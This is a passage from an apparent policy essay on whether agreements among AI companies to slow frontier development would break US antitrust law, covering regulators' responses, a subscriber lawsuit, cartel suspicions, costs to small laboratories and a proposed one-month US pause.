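An agreement among AI companies to slow down may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exceptions for joint research give only partial protection. A good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work, and Amodei's case for pacing similarly depends on the claim that competition creates danger.

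AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Other current and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also doubted that safety work needed an exemption. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

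These officials and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Under a 2014 policy statement, companies can share technical information about cyberattacks with little legal risk. Similarly, a laboratory could probably warn its rivals that a training method makes models deceptive. But as Mondaq points out, the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether laboratories can agree not to train a larger model for three months. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether such an agreement needed special protection.

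By then, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed in September that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it privately. Altman said OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin work on safety.

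A company can ask the Justice Department to review a planned arrangement and say whether it would sue. That would offer some comfort but wouldn't prevent private lawsuits like this one. A law that set the same speed limit for every company would be safer, because companies would be obeying the government and wouldn't need a deal with their rivals.

Companies might also hold back without a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it can see the other doing the same and expects that racing would make the other race too. Antitrust law generally allows a company to decide independently how to respond to its rivals' public actions. If embedded evaluators published enough for each laboratory to see how fast the others were moving, the laboratories could perhaps keep to a slower pace without promising each other anything. But a court might treat public statements of support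 as an agreement, as the four subscribers do, so this approach still has some legal risk.

### Who benefits from a slower race

Many critics think pacing would protect the companies that are already ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

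The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the new rules. It says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, the cost is $200 million a year. The 29 new laboratories in *The Economist*'s count had raised an average of about $800 million each, so a similar contract would use up a quarter of that in its first year. A small laboratory would need less checking than Anthropic, but the example shows how a fixed cost can favour large companies.

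A speed limit at the frontier has nearly the opposite effect, because it holds back the leading companies and lets others catch up. Critics therefore have a stronger case against expensive audits, licences and standards that the leaders write themselves than against pacing. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability, with the government paying the evaluators, would address much of their complaint, but the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plan to set up without government oversight would not.

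The suspicion of a cartel is harder to remove. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model gain from pacing only by avoiding disaster, but real companies that slowed down together would also save money on chips and face less pressure to improve their products. An outside authority would have to judge how much of a slowdown was needed for safety, because the companies could profit from making it longer.

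Pacing among American companies would not end the race with China either, and neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and said "whoever wins AI wins". The state newspaper *China Daily* called the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei made that response more likely by offering to cooperate while calling for tighter restrictions on chips for China. The restrictions may be necessary to protect the American lead while companies slow down, but they also give Beijing a reason to think keeping that lead is the plan's real purpose.

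A companion note in Forethought's series suggests waiting until the danger is more obvious. Once AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is a seventh of a seven-month lead, so the United States would still be well ahead. But Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work, and a month is very little time for diplomacy. Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect four years after talks on them began in 1969.
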